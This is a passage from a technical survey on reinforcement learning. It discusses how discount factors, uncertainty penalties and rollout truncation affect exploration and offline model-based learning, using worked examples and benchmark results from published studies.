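Two later Atari systems use shorter horizons for exploration in a different way. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) trains a family of policies that each give novelty a different weight. The policy that ignores novelty has a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. The policy that weights novelty most has a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 100 steps.

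Their reason is about the two kinds of reward, not uncertainty about value. The reward for novelty comes at almost every step and has a small range, so a short horizon is enough to learn from it. For the game's own score, they want the discounted sum to be as close as possible to the undiscounted total.

In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) extend the range of discount factors to between 0.99 and 0.9999, or effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps, over 32 policies. At the start of each episode, an automatic controller picks a policy based on recent undiscounted game scores. Badia and colleagues expected the controller to favor exploratory policies with short horizons early in training and less exploratory policies with longer horizons later. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. *Human-level Atari 200x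 faster* (2022) builds on Agent57 and its controller.

Neither system has a γ_U in the strict sense, because each policy discounts reward and novelty by the same factor. Agent57 uses separate networks for the two, which would make separate discounts easy to add, but it does so to handle differences in scale and noise. It is also unclear how much the discount factors contributed to Agent57's success, because it also introduced the controller, the separate networks and training on longer sequences.

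### Whether the results apply to cautious agents

All these experiments concern exploration, where a bonus can help even if it is the wrong size. Burda and colleagues observed that once their agent had collected every reward it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such moments. A cautious agent should use the same novelty signal to avoid these dangers.

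Novelty also isn't always epistemic uncertainty. In Never Give Up, part of the novelty signal resets each episode, so even a state the agent has visited thousands of times can earn a bonus. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict. Their agent visited more of its environment than one using random network distillation in two mazes and an object-moving task. They list it as an advantage that the reward doesn't fall to zero as the agent covers the environment. This would be a defect in a cautious agent, whose penalty for limited data should disappear as data accumulate.

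A separate discount factor for uncertainty, γ_U, could be used in a pessimistic method such as the conservative agent of Zhou and colleagues. Their agent works backwards through an imagined run, adding the local uncertainty at each step to the following step's uncertainty multiplied by the derived factor, γ². Replacing that γ² with γ_U would be a small change to the algorithm, and the γ in the local term could stay as it is.

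A limited search found no experiment that varied γ_U alone in a pessimistic or safe agent, though one may exist. Some safe agents give expected harm its own discount factor, but that changes the weight of the harm, not the weight of the uncertainty about it. A fair test would retune β for each value of γ_U, since otherwise a smaller γ_U might do better only because it shrank the whole penalty. It would also need hazards at different distances. For example, suppose the robot's uncertainty about a threshold 100 steps ahead has a standard deviation of 50 at the threshold. At γ = 0.99, this should contribute about 18 to the standard deviation of the present value. With γ_U = 0.9, it contributes 0.26, so the robot would show almost no caution until it was close to the threshold.

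## Cutting uncertainty off after a fixed or adaptive number of steps

A discount factor γ_U gradually reduces the weight of distant uncertainty, but a designer can also stop counting uncertainty after some step. Researchers use "truncation" for several practices. An agent can sum local uncertainty over the next k steps and ignore the rest, and only this practice removes distant uncertainty from the penalty. It can instead add an estimate of the uncertainty after step k to that sum, which keeps the full horizon. An agent that learns from rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps generated by a learned model, can also end each rollout early and use its value estimate for the remaining steps.

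### Counting only the next k steps

If the local uncertainty is σ² at every step, the sum over k steps is:

U_k = σ²(1 + γ² + … + γ^(2(k−1))) = σ²(1−γ^(2k))/(1−γ²)

The full sum is σ²/(1−γ²), so the agent keeps a share 1−γ^(2k) of the variance.

| k | Share kept, γ = 0.99 | Standard deviation, γ = 0.99 | Share kept, γ = 0.999 | Standard deviation, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 3.0σ | 2% | 3.1σ |
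| 50 | 63% | 5.6σ | 10% | 6.9σ |
| 230 | 99% | 7.1σ | 37% | 13.6σ |
| No cut-off | 100% | 7.1σ | 100% | 22.4σ |

When the cut-off k is well below the effective horizon H, the standard deviation is close to σ√k at any γ, so a fixed k stops the penalty from growing with the horizon. Keeping 99% of the variance takes about 2.3H steps, and a cut-off that late has little effect.

The shares are calculated as if every step were equally uncertain. Suppose γ is 0.99, k is 10, and the robot can enter either of two corridors. In the first, every room has an estimated reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second starts with ten such rooms, but the robot has hardly ever seen the rooms after them, which each have an estimated reward of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The ten-step standard deviation is 0.6 for both corridors. Over the full horizon, it is 1.4 for the first and 12.8 for the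 second.

With β = 2, the full penalty gives pessimistic values of about 97 for the familiar corridor and 83 for the other, so the robot takes the familiar one. The ten-step penalty gives 99 and 108, so the robot takes the other corridor, because the agent still counts the rewards after step ten but ignores their uncertainty. After the robot has cleaned one room, the first unfamiliar room falls within the ten steps, and the standard deviation jumps from 0.6 to 1.9. As with a small γ_U, the robot may then turn back partway, but it can't if a door has locked behind it.

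Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, write out the term that a k-step sum leaves out. Their agent looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and puts a learned value estimate at the end of each branch. With independent errors, the variance of a branch of k steps is:

u₀ + γ²u₁ + … + γ^(2(k−1))u_{k−1} + γ^(2k) Var[V̂(s_k)]

A plain cut-off sets the last term to zero. At γ = 0.99 and k = 10, that term has a weight of 0.82. The term can be large even for an agent that knows the rules of its environment perfectly, because the agent learned V̂ from limited experience. Oren and colleagues estimate this term with the uncertainty Bellman equation and correct the estimate for unfamiliar states.

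They compared this agent with one that used the same equation but didn't carry uncertainty through its search. In DeepSea, the grid with one distant reward, the first agent needed far fewer steps. When both had to learn the environment's transitions, the second solved the 40 × 40 grid in only two of five runs and the 50 × 50 grid in none. Looking ahead explicitly therefore improved on the learned estimate alone. The comparison doesn't include an agent that looks ahead and drops the last term, so it doesn't measure how much worse a plain cut-off performs.

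### Longer targets that still bootstrap

Substituting the uncertainty Bellman equation into itself n times gives an n-step learning target:

u₀ + γ²u₁ + … + γ^(2(n−1))u_{n−1} + γ^(2n) U(s_n)

For a fixed policy, the number of steps n changes how fast U is learned but not the solution. If the estimate of U starts out wrong by the same amount everywhere, a one-step update at γ = 0.99 leaves 98% of the error, while a 150-step update leaves 5%.

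*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for values. In an idealized scheme with deterministic transitions, adding k-step targets that bootstrap with weight γᵏ leaves the solution unchanged and never slows convergence to it.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested one-step and 150-step targets for uncertainty on 57 Atari games. Both agents learned their action values from one-step targets, so only the uncertainty estimates differed. The table gives scores as a percentage of a human expert's, after 200 million frames of training with three random seeds per game. DQN is the standard agent they built the others on.

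| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with random exploration | 79.4 | 688.6 | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus at each step | 76.7 | 472.9 | 24 |
| One-step uncertainty targets | 94.5 | 776.4 | 26 |
| 150-step uncertainty targets | 126.4 | 439.9 | 35 |

The median and the mean give opposite rankings because some agents scored extremely high in one game, Atlantis. The median is the better guide, as O'Donoghue and colleagues say, and it fits the per-game results, in which the 150-step agent had the highest score in 32 games and the one-step agent in 14. In a longer run on Montezuma's Revenge, the 150-step agent reached about 3,000 points, which is several rooms into the game.

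These results favor spreading uncertainty quickly over long distances, which is nearly the opposite of cutting it off. At γ = 0.99 with constant local uncertainty, the 150 steps already account for 95% of the variance, and the bootstrapped term supplies the rest. Some of the gain may have come simply from the 150-step agent exploring more, since the long targets probably made its uncertainty estimates grow faster and every game used the same coefficient on √U.

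### Short rollouts with a penalty

A learned model predicts each imagined state from its own previous prediction, so its errors can compound along a rollout. The offline algorithm in *MOPO* (2020) therefore subtracts λ times the model's estimated error from every imagined reward. Its guarantee compares the learned policy with all policies that stay where the estimated error is small. In practice, the algorithm's rollouts start from states in the dataset and last only one to five steps.

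The penalty keeps accumulating past the end of a five-step rollout, because the agent bootstraps there from a value that it also learned from penalized rewards. If the penalty is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, it lowers the value by 10 in total, whether the rollouts have 5 steps or 500, as long as the value estimate at the last state is accurate.

*MOReL* (2020) describes a harsher rule. Its algorithm classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown by how much an ensemble of models disagrees about the outcome. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT and a reward of −κ. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this rule truncation and describes MOPO's penalty as a negative bonus. The halting rule does not penalize uncertainty below the threshold, however many steps it lasts, so a corridor of 500 rooms that each fall just short of the threshold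 has no penalty.

The discount factor γ still affects how much performance a halting agent loses. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), one part of this loss depends on the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until a good policy first enters unknown territory. A longer horizon therefore increases the loss from the same distant gap in the data.

Whether halting discourages the agent from entering uncertain regions also depends on the value assigned to halting. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent ends a rollout when it reaches an uncertain region and counts no later rewards, which the paper shows is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This is pessimistic for the cleaning robot, whose rewards are never negative. But in a task with a reward of -1 per step until the goal,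 0 would be the best possible value, so the agent would have an incentive to enter uncertain regions. A sufficiently negative reward for halting removes that incentive.

### Longer rollouts with larger penalties

The MOPO experiments tried only two rollout lengths, 1 and 5, and two penalty coefficients, also 1 and 5. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) searched much more widely on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

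They first fixed the rollout length at 20 steps on every dataset, used the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty, and let the algorithm adjust the penalty coefficient. The average score was 49.0, 43% above MOPO's, even though MOPO's settings had been chosen separately for each task. An automated search for the best settings on each dataset then raised the average to 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO in the same code. The best rollout length was above five steps in 10 of the 12 datasets and above 30 in 6. On one hopper dataset, the search gave 42 steps and a coefficient of 37, and the score rose from 17 to 69.

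Lu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of model errors. When they replayed imagined trajectories in the real simulator, the errors came in spikes, after which the model often returned to valid states. Longer rollouts contain more spikes, but a penalty that responds to them can make the rollouts safe to learn from. A fixed cap on rollout length discards good imagined data along with the bad.

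The experiments don't isolate the effect of rollout length, because the 20-step setting also changed the type of penalty and how its coefficient was set, and the automated search varied the number of models as well. The results suggest that five steps is often too short when the penalty is good enough, and that the best length depends on the penalty.

### Ending rollouts by uncertainty, without a penalty

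*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, maximizes the average return over the models that fit the data, rather than the return under an unfavorable one. It trains an ensemble of 100 models, picks one at the start of each rollout and keeps it to the end. The agent remembers the whole episode, so it can infer which model resembles its environment and adapt.

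A small example shows the intended benefit. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and its data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine forever, no matter how much the second pays. Without a penalty, the agent tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever is better. The agent loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second is much better.

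NEUBAY uses uncertainty only to decide where a rollout ends. Ni and colleagues measure the ensemble's disagreement on every state-action pair in the dataset and set the stopping threshold at the ζ-quantile of those values. With ζ = 1.0, a rollout continues until the disagreement exceeds the largest value in the dataset or the episode ends. When high uncertainty ends a rollout, the agent bootstraps from its value estimate.

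Earlier algorithms with uncertainty thresholds also capped rollout length, at between 5 and about 50 steps in the examples Ni and colleagues list. NEUBAY has no cap except the length of the episode. In nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of its rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000. NEUBAY compares each step's uncertainty with the threshold separately, so many moderately uncertain steps in a row don't end a rollout.

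Such long rollouts require a stable model. Ni and colleagues normalize the features inside each network, which bounds how far a predicted state can move in one step, so total drift grows at most linearly with the number of steps. The worst errors exploded in 16 of 18 test setups without normalization and in none with it.

### How short rollouts raise value estimates

After k imagined steps, the estimate at the start of the rollout rests on:

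r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_{k−1} + γᵏV̂(s_k)

The rewards come from the model and the last term from the value network. With γ = 0.99, if the value at s_k is 20 too high, the estimate at the start is too high by 19.4 for k = 3, 18.1 for k = 10 and 1.5 for k = 256.

The value at the end of a rollout is likely to be too high, because the policy favors overestimated actions. Updates can correct this error earlier in the rollout, but some states appear only at the ends of rollouts, where the agent uses their values as targets and never updates them directly. Earlier work described this "edge-of-reach" problem in penalized agents, and Ni and colleagues show that it also affects Bayesian ones.

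The error can also feed on itself, because a network that raises its estimate for one state tends to raise it for similar states. Suppose, as a simplification, that the error at the end of every rollout is the error at the start plus a constant c. Then the error at the start is E = γᵏ(E + c), so:

E = cγᵏ/(1−γᵏ)

When k is much smaller than H, this is roughly cH/k, because the agent in effect chains H/k rollouts together and adds an error at each join. A longer effective horizon therefore increases the total error from short rollouts. The next table compares this calculation for γ = 0.99, NEUBAY's discount factor, with NEUBAY's average score on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets at fixed rollout lengths.

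| Rollout length k | Weight of the last value | E for c = 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 33 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 70.6 |
| Adaptive, ζ = 1.0 | varies | varies | 80.1 |

Tightening the uncertainty threshold had much the same effect as shortening the rollouts. The average fell from 80.1 at ζ = 1.0 to 69.6 at 0.999, 45.1 at 0.99 and 22.5 at 0.9, where most rollouts lasted one to ten steps. Stopping sooner made the agent rely less on its model and more on its value network. In the failed runs, the estimated values were far above the returns the agents actually received.

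The averages combine very different results for different robots. Between ζ = 1.0 and ζ = 0.9, the half-cheetah's average fell only from 74 to 60, while the hopper's fell from 76 to 4 and the walker's from 90 to 4. This may be partly because the hopper and walker tasks end when the robot falls, while the half-cheetah task doesn't.

Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment with ζ = 1.0, and they kept those settings when they tightened the threshold. Retuning might have narrowed the gap, but it probably wouldn't have raised the score from 22.5 to anywhere near 80.1. The result also held with a simpler method for training the value network, which averaged 70.3 at ζ = 1.0 and 23.6 at ζ = 0.9.

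### Putting the penalty back

NEUBAY is competitive with other methods but not dominant. On D4RL locomotion, it scored 80.1 and the best penalized method scored 83.6. On NeoRL, a similar benchmark with less varied data, the scores were 64.7 and 73.3. NEUBAY had the best average on 7 of 33 datasets and did best where the data came from poor policies or covered a fair range of behavior.

To test whether a penalty would help, Ni and colleagues subtracted λ times the ensemble's disagreement from each imagined reward. They first divided the disagreement by its average over the dataset, so the penalty is λ at a step of average uncertainty. The rollouts still ended at ζ = 1.0. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The last column covers the four AntMaze datasets on which the algorithm's score was not close to zero.

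| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

At γ = 0.99, a penalty coefficient of 1 subtracts nearly 100 over a long rollout of average uncertainty. Smaller coefficients barely changed the D4RL average but greatly changed scores on individual datasets. One hopper score rose from 54 to 106 at λ = 0.2 and another doubled at λ = 0.04, but no single coefficient produced both gains. The penalty sums standard deviations across steps, so it may also have been the wrong size in states where errors are independent.

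These experiments don't show that short rollouts fail for every agent. MOPO and its successors combine them with a penalty, and the penalty limits the overestimates that ruined NEUBAY's short-rollout versions. Ni and colleagues also describe a concurrent system, ADM-v2, that runs its rollouts for the whole 1,000-step episode without bootstrapping. Long rollouts helped it most when its penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt when the penalty was light. A designer therefore has to choose the rollout length and the penalty together.

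NEUBAY does worst on AntMaze. It averaged about 29 across all six datasets, compared with 65 for the best model-based method, and scored essentially zero in the two large mazes. Tightening ζ from 1.0 to 0.9 mattered much less here, lowering the four-dataset average from 43.2 to 32.7. The agent gets no useful reward until it first reaches the goal, and in the failed runs it often stayed near the start or ran into walls. Ni and colleagues blame limited exploration and the difficulty of modeling a robot in contact with its surroundings.

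They don't explain why even λ = 0.04 was so harmful, but discounting may have contributed. In their version of the task, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, the return for reaching a goal 300 steps away is only 4.9 higher than for never reaching it. A penalty of 0.04 per step lowers the return of a trip of average uncertainty by about 3.8, and by more if the route is unfamiliar. The agent then has little reason to set out if it can wait in a well-known corner with almost no uncertainty penalty.

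## The discount factor as a source of caution in offline learning

The remedies so far leave the agent's horizon for reward unchanged. A designer can also lower γ for both reward and uncertainty, which takes a single change to the algorithm. This can make the agent less cautious. Under the H² penalty with 1,000 observations of each action, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the pessimistic value of always cleaning from −216 to 7, so a robot that would have called the attendant now keeps cleaning. This seems to contradict some research on offline learning, which describes a lower γ as a form of pessimism.

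Both descriptions are right, because they refer to different kinds of caution. A lower γ shrinks any penalty the agent computes from its data. It also makes the agent rely less on distant rewards, whether or not it has good data about them.

### Training with one horizon and judging by another

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The designer judges the agent's performance using the evaluation discount factor, γ_e, while the agent plans or trains with the guidance discount factor, γ. Their effective horizons are h_e = 1/(1−γ_e) and h = 1/(1−γ). An agent that knew its environment exactly would have no reason to use a γ other than γ_e, except to save computation. But if its model or value function is inaccurate, an agent may perform better, as judged by γ_e, when it uses a lower γ.

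Tetris provided an early example of a lower discount factor producing a much better player. A line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor for evaluating a player is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a player with a standard method that approximates values from a fixed set of features of the board. When trained with γ = 1, the player removed about 4,000 lines per game. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, an effective horizon of six to eight moves, it removed a little over 20,000. These are averages over ten training runs, with 100 games each.

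Petrik and Scherrer first looked for an explanation in the standard error bounds. If the error of each approximation step is a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, the bound on the resulting loss grows as h³, while the loss from using the wrong discount factor is at most h_e − h. Lowering γ can therefore reduce the sum of the two bounds. But they also showed that the true loss can't grow faster than h in a fixed environment, so the h³ bound greatly exaggerates the benefit.

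Their second explanation is about when rewards arrive. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so a player clears a line and earns a reward about every 2.5 moves, while the approximation adds an error at every move. Lowering γ therefore removes more error than reward. These errors come from a crude set of features, and more data wouldn't reduce them, so they aren't epistemic uncertainty in the sense used here.

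Jiang and colleagues studied errors that do come from limited data. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from samples and plans as if the estimates were correct, without any penalty. They attribute the benefit of a lower γ to reduced overfitting. With known rewards and γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, whatever the transition probabilities (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. For γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Sampling errors can therefore lead an agent to many more wrong policies when γ is high than when it is low.

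They tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and γ_e = 0.99, giving the agent between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every environment, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. At that average, the agent plans over a horizon of less than three steps, although it is evaluated over a horizon of a hundred. These environments probably favor short horizons, because each action can lead to half of all the states and the effects of a choice soon fade. An agent with such a low γ would do very badly in a corridor with a reward at its far end.

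An offline agent can't try several discount factors in the real environment to see which works best, so Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The designer splits the data, plans on one part with each candidate γ, and evaluates the resulting policies with γ_e in a model built from the other part. In their random environments, no fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but the cross-validated choice came close to the best throughout. They warn that a model built from little data can make short-sighted policies look better than they are, because it understates the environment's randomness.

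### Shrinking value estimates toward zero

A lower γ also acts directly on value estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a common bootstrapping algorithm, training with γ gives exactly the same estimates as training with γ_e, multiplying every reward by γ_e/γ, and adding this penalty to the training loss (with a matching change in the learning rate):

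λV̂(s)², where λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ)

For γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, λ is 0.021 and the rewards increase by 4%. In the single room with a reward of 1, the penalty lowers the estimate from 100 to 20, as it should.

This penalty differs from the pessimistic one in two ways. First, it pulls estimates toward zero rather than always downward. If every reward is −1, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the estimated value from −100 to −20. Second, it applies once for each visit in the data. As Amit and colleagues point out, it therefore has less influence on rarely visited states and none on states missing from the dataset. A penalty for epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, is largest where data are scarce.

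Amit and colleagues measured how well an agent could estimate the value of a fixed policy in a 4 × 4 grid. Across 1,000 random environments with γ_e = 0.99, a lower γ clearly reduced the error when the dataset was small. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates did about as well. Both helped less when the data were concentrated in a few states, and more when transitions between regions of the environment were slow. They also trained simulated robots with 20 random seeds per setting. With 200,000 steps of experience, a γ of around 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps a lower γ was generally better. The robots collected their own data, so these runs tested learning from limited data, not offline learning.

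### The best horizon for a given amount of data

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the offline case and separate two effects. They call the first regularization. It concerns an agent that already subtracts an uncertainty penalty at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the agent's loss, compared with the best policy and judged by γ_e, is at most

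A h² + h_e − h

The first term accounts for estimation error. Here A is a constant divided by √N, where N is the number of samples. The constant is larger when the environment is more complicated or the dataset poorly covers what the best policy would do. The h² arises in the same way as the H² penalty. The second term, h_e − h, is the most reward the agent can lose by planning over the shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues derived the same second term, and a first term of the same order, for their agent, which has no penalty.

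The constant also contains a logarithm that changes slowly with γ and N. If it stays fixed, the derivative of the bound with respect to h is 2Ah − 1, and the bound is smallest at

h = 1/(2A)

or at h_e, if that is shorter. Suppose A = 0.01 and h_e = 100.

| Guidance γ | h | A h² | h_e − h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
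| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The best horizon is 50 steps. Since A falls as 1/√N, the best horizon grows as √N. With four times as much data, A is 0.005 and the agent should use the full 100 steps. With a quarter of the original data, it should use 25.

These numbers shouldn't guide the choice of γ for a real agent. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so a guarantee that the loss is at most 75 rules out very little. Hu and colleagues note that the second term is usually very loose. A robot choosing between two brushes loses nothing by planning only one step ahead if both choices lead to the same next room. If the real loss from a shorter horizon were only a fifth of h_e − h, the best horizon in the numerical example would fall from 50 to 10 steps.

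The best horizon's growth with √N also depends on the h² in the first term. If estimation errors grew as h^1.5, the best horizon would be h = 4/(9A²), which grows in proportion to N. If they grew in proportion to h, no intermediate horizon would be best. The total would be h_e − (1−A)h, which falls as h grows whenever A is below 1, so the agent should then use the full horizon. How much a designer should lower γ therefore depends on how fast errors grow with the horizon in the given environment.

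The bound also explains why an explicit penalty and a lower γ can partly replace each other. In one test, Hu and colleagues varied both γ and the strength of a term that keeps the policy close to the behavior in the data. The best γ was generally higher when that term was stronger.

### A small chance of disaster at every step

The second effect is the one that Hu and colleagues call pessimism. Take an agent that plans with γ_e but suspects its model. It assumes that at each step, with probability ε, something other than the modeled transition happens, and that it then lands in the worst possible state. Its values obey

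Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ_e(1−ε) E[V(s′)] + γ_e ε V_min

where V_min is the value of the worst state. The last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't change which action is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of γ_e(1−ε). The agent that fears disaster therefore chooses exactly the same actions as one that trusts its model but has a lower γ.

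Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to adding a chance ε = 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%, of getting stuck forever at each step. If being stuck forever is worth 0, always cleaning has a value of 20. With this chance, the robot would get stuck after 25 steps on average and would have a less than 2% chance of lasting 100 steps.

In this equivalence, ε doesn't depend on the data. It is the same 4% chance in a room the robot has cleaned 10,000 times without trouble and in a room it has never entered. Suppose one corridor gives a reward of 1 per room, based on 1,000 cleanings of each room, and another gives 1.1, based on a single cleaning of each. Their values are 100 and 110 at γ = 0.99, and 20 and 22 at γ = 0.95. The robot chooses the unfamiliar corridor at any γ, whereas a penalty based on the number of observations could make it choose the familiar one.

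A lower γ also won't make this robot call the attendant. As long as its estimated rewards are positive, their discounted sum is positive too, so continuing looks better than stopping, which is worth 0. A lower γ makes the agent less willing to give up reward now for reward later. That amounts to caution about missing data only if the poorly understood rewards also tend to be the distant ones.

In offline learning, value errors are often positive because the agent bootstraps from estimates that tend to be too high. If each bootstrapping step adds an error of c, the discounted errors add up to 99c at γ = 0.99 and 19c at γ = 0.95. A lower γ shrinks both the overestimates and the penalty meant to offset them.

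Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an agent whose only form of pessimism is a lower discount factor. They shrink ε in proportion to 1/√N, so γ rises toward γ_e as data accumulate, and the loss is at most of order h_e²/√N. The bound uses the evaluation horizon, h_e, so lowering γ doesn't reduce the exponent on the horizon.

The algorithm in Hu and colleagues' proof can reduce the discount factor by a different amount for each state and action, rather than lowering γ uniformly. It picks the least favorable reductions whose average over the dataset is at most ε. Hu and colleagues consider this difference technical, but it affects where the algorithm is cautious. The average does not limit the reduction for an action missing from the dataset, so the algorithm can ignore every reward that would follow that action. This makes it cautious specifically where data are missing, which a single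 γ cannot do. The proof is therefore weaker support for lowering γ everywhere than the theorem suggests.

### Tests on offline data

Hu and colleagues first tested a lower γ in 100 random environments, each a 30 × 30 grid with ten actions per state and γ_e = 0.95. They hid half of the state-action pairs from the agent. The agent was limited to actions that occurred in its data, except for a small share of the hidden ones that it included by mistake. A lower γ greatly reduced the largest error in its values, and the best γ fell as that share rose. In a second test, an agent without this restriction also benefited from a lower γ, and benefited more when more pairs were hidden.

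This seems to conflict with Amit and colleagues' finding that a lower γ helps less when the data are uneven, but the two groups studied different tasks. Amit and colleagues used a fixed policy, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents chose the action with the highest estimated value, so they tended to choose overestimated ones. A lower γ reduces how much the estimate for an action missing from the data affects the estimates for earlier states, though it doesn't correct the estimate itself.

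The main experiments used the D4RL robots with deliberately poor datasets, each containing 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and up to 100 fragments of random behavior. Hu and colleagues ran three offline algorithms: TD3+BC, which adds a term for imitating the data; BCQ, which considers only actions resembling those in the data; and COMBO, which trains partly on rollouts from a learned model. The lower γ was 0.95 in most cases and 0.9 for BCQ and COMBO on the hopper. In each cell below, the first score is for γ = 0.99 and the second is for the lower γ.

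| Robot | Random fragments | TD3+BC | BCQ | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 62.0 → 52.2 | 59.6 → 51.5 | 26.1 → 65.5 |
| Walker | 100 | 2.1 → 46.6 | 18.6 → 52.1 | 13.3 → 70.7 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 → 51.0 | 52.8 → 40.3 | 1.5 → 53.5 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 → 46.3 | 1.0 → 41.6 | 1.3 → 52.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 45.3 → 46.9 | 40.2 → 42.1 | 32.6 → 27.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 35.4 → 36.4 | 30.0 → 29.3 |

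The lower γ gave a worse score in 12 of the 36 combinations tested. It reduced the scores of TD3+BC and BCQ by up to 15 points on the walker and hopper when the data contained few or no random fragments, and COMBO also scored worse with it on every half-cheetah dataset. When the data contained 50 or more random fragments, the lower γ restored the performance of all three algorithms on the walker and hopper.

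The failures at γ = 0.99 were abrupt. On the walker, TD3+BC scored 60.9 with ten random fragments and 4.3 with fifty. This looks more like value estimates growing out of control than like a slightly wrong balance between caution and reward. Suppose a network generalizes so strongly that raising the next state's value by 1 raises the network's estimate of that value by 1.03 after an update. At γ = 0.99, each round of bootstrapping multiplies an error by 1.02, so it grows without limit. At γ = 0.95, the factor is 0.98 and the error shrinks toward zero. If this is what happened, the lower γ worked mainly by making training stable. Ni and colleagues also reduced their dependence on bootstrapped values, but they used long rollouts without a penalty and could keep γ at 0.99.

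Hu and colleagues also varied the number of good trajectories from zero to 1,000, with 100 random fragments in every dataset. For TD3+BC, the best γ between 0.89 and 0.99 rose with the number of good trajectories, as expected from the bound. They recommend a higher γ for datasets as large as the standard ones in D4RL.

The test of the second effect used SAC-N, a standard algorithm with an ensemble of N value networks, and added no other offline method. The most striking results come from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated hand, when the data came from experts and N was 50.

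| Task | γ = 0.99 | Lower γ |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 3.6 | 97.1 |
| Door | 2.2 | 106.4 |
| Hammer | 65.5 | 100.6 |
| Relocate | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The lower γ was 0.9 for the Adroit door task and 0.95 for the others. On the half-cheetah, with two networks, γ = 0.95 beat 0.99 on all five standard datasets, by between 2.5 and 28 points. But SAC-N normally trains on the lowest estimate in its ensemble, which is already pessimistic, and strongly so with 50 networks. The Adroit results are therefore better evidence that a lower γ helps a pessimistic agent than that it can replace pessimism. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a lower γ alone doesn't match the best offline algorithms, which they attribute to a single number affecting every state and action.

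Hu and colleagues compared γ = 0.98 with 0.99 for another offline algorithm on the AntMaze tasks. The lower γ scored higher in the large maze (45.7 against 37.8) and the medium one (73.6 against 71.0), but slightly lower in the smallest (86.7 against 87.4). The two gains came even though the agent receives its reward only at the goal, which might seem to make a shorter horizon especially harmful.

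They argue that such rare rewards make the best γ higher, because the value no longer grows with h and the estimation term loses one of its two factors of h. Petrik and Scherrer used rare rewards to argue for a lower γ, but their argument concerns the error from shortening the horizon. That error is limited in Tetris because a reward keeps arriving every few moves. In a maze, having only a single reward limits how large the estimation errors can become. The AntMaze results suggest that the usual γ of 0.99 can be too high even then.

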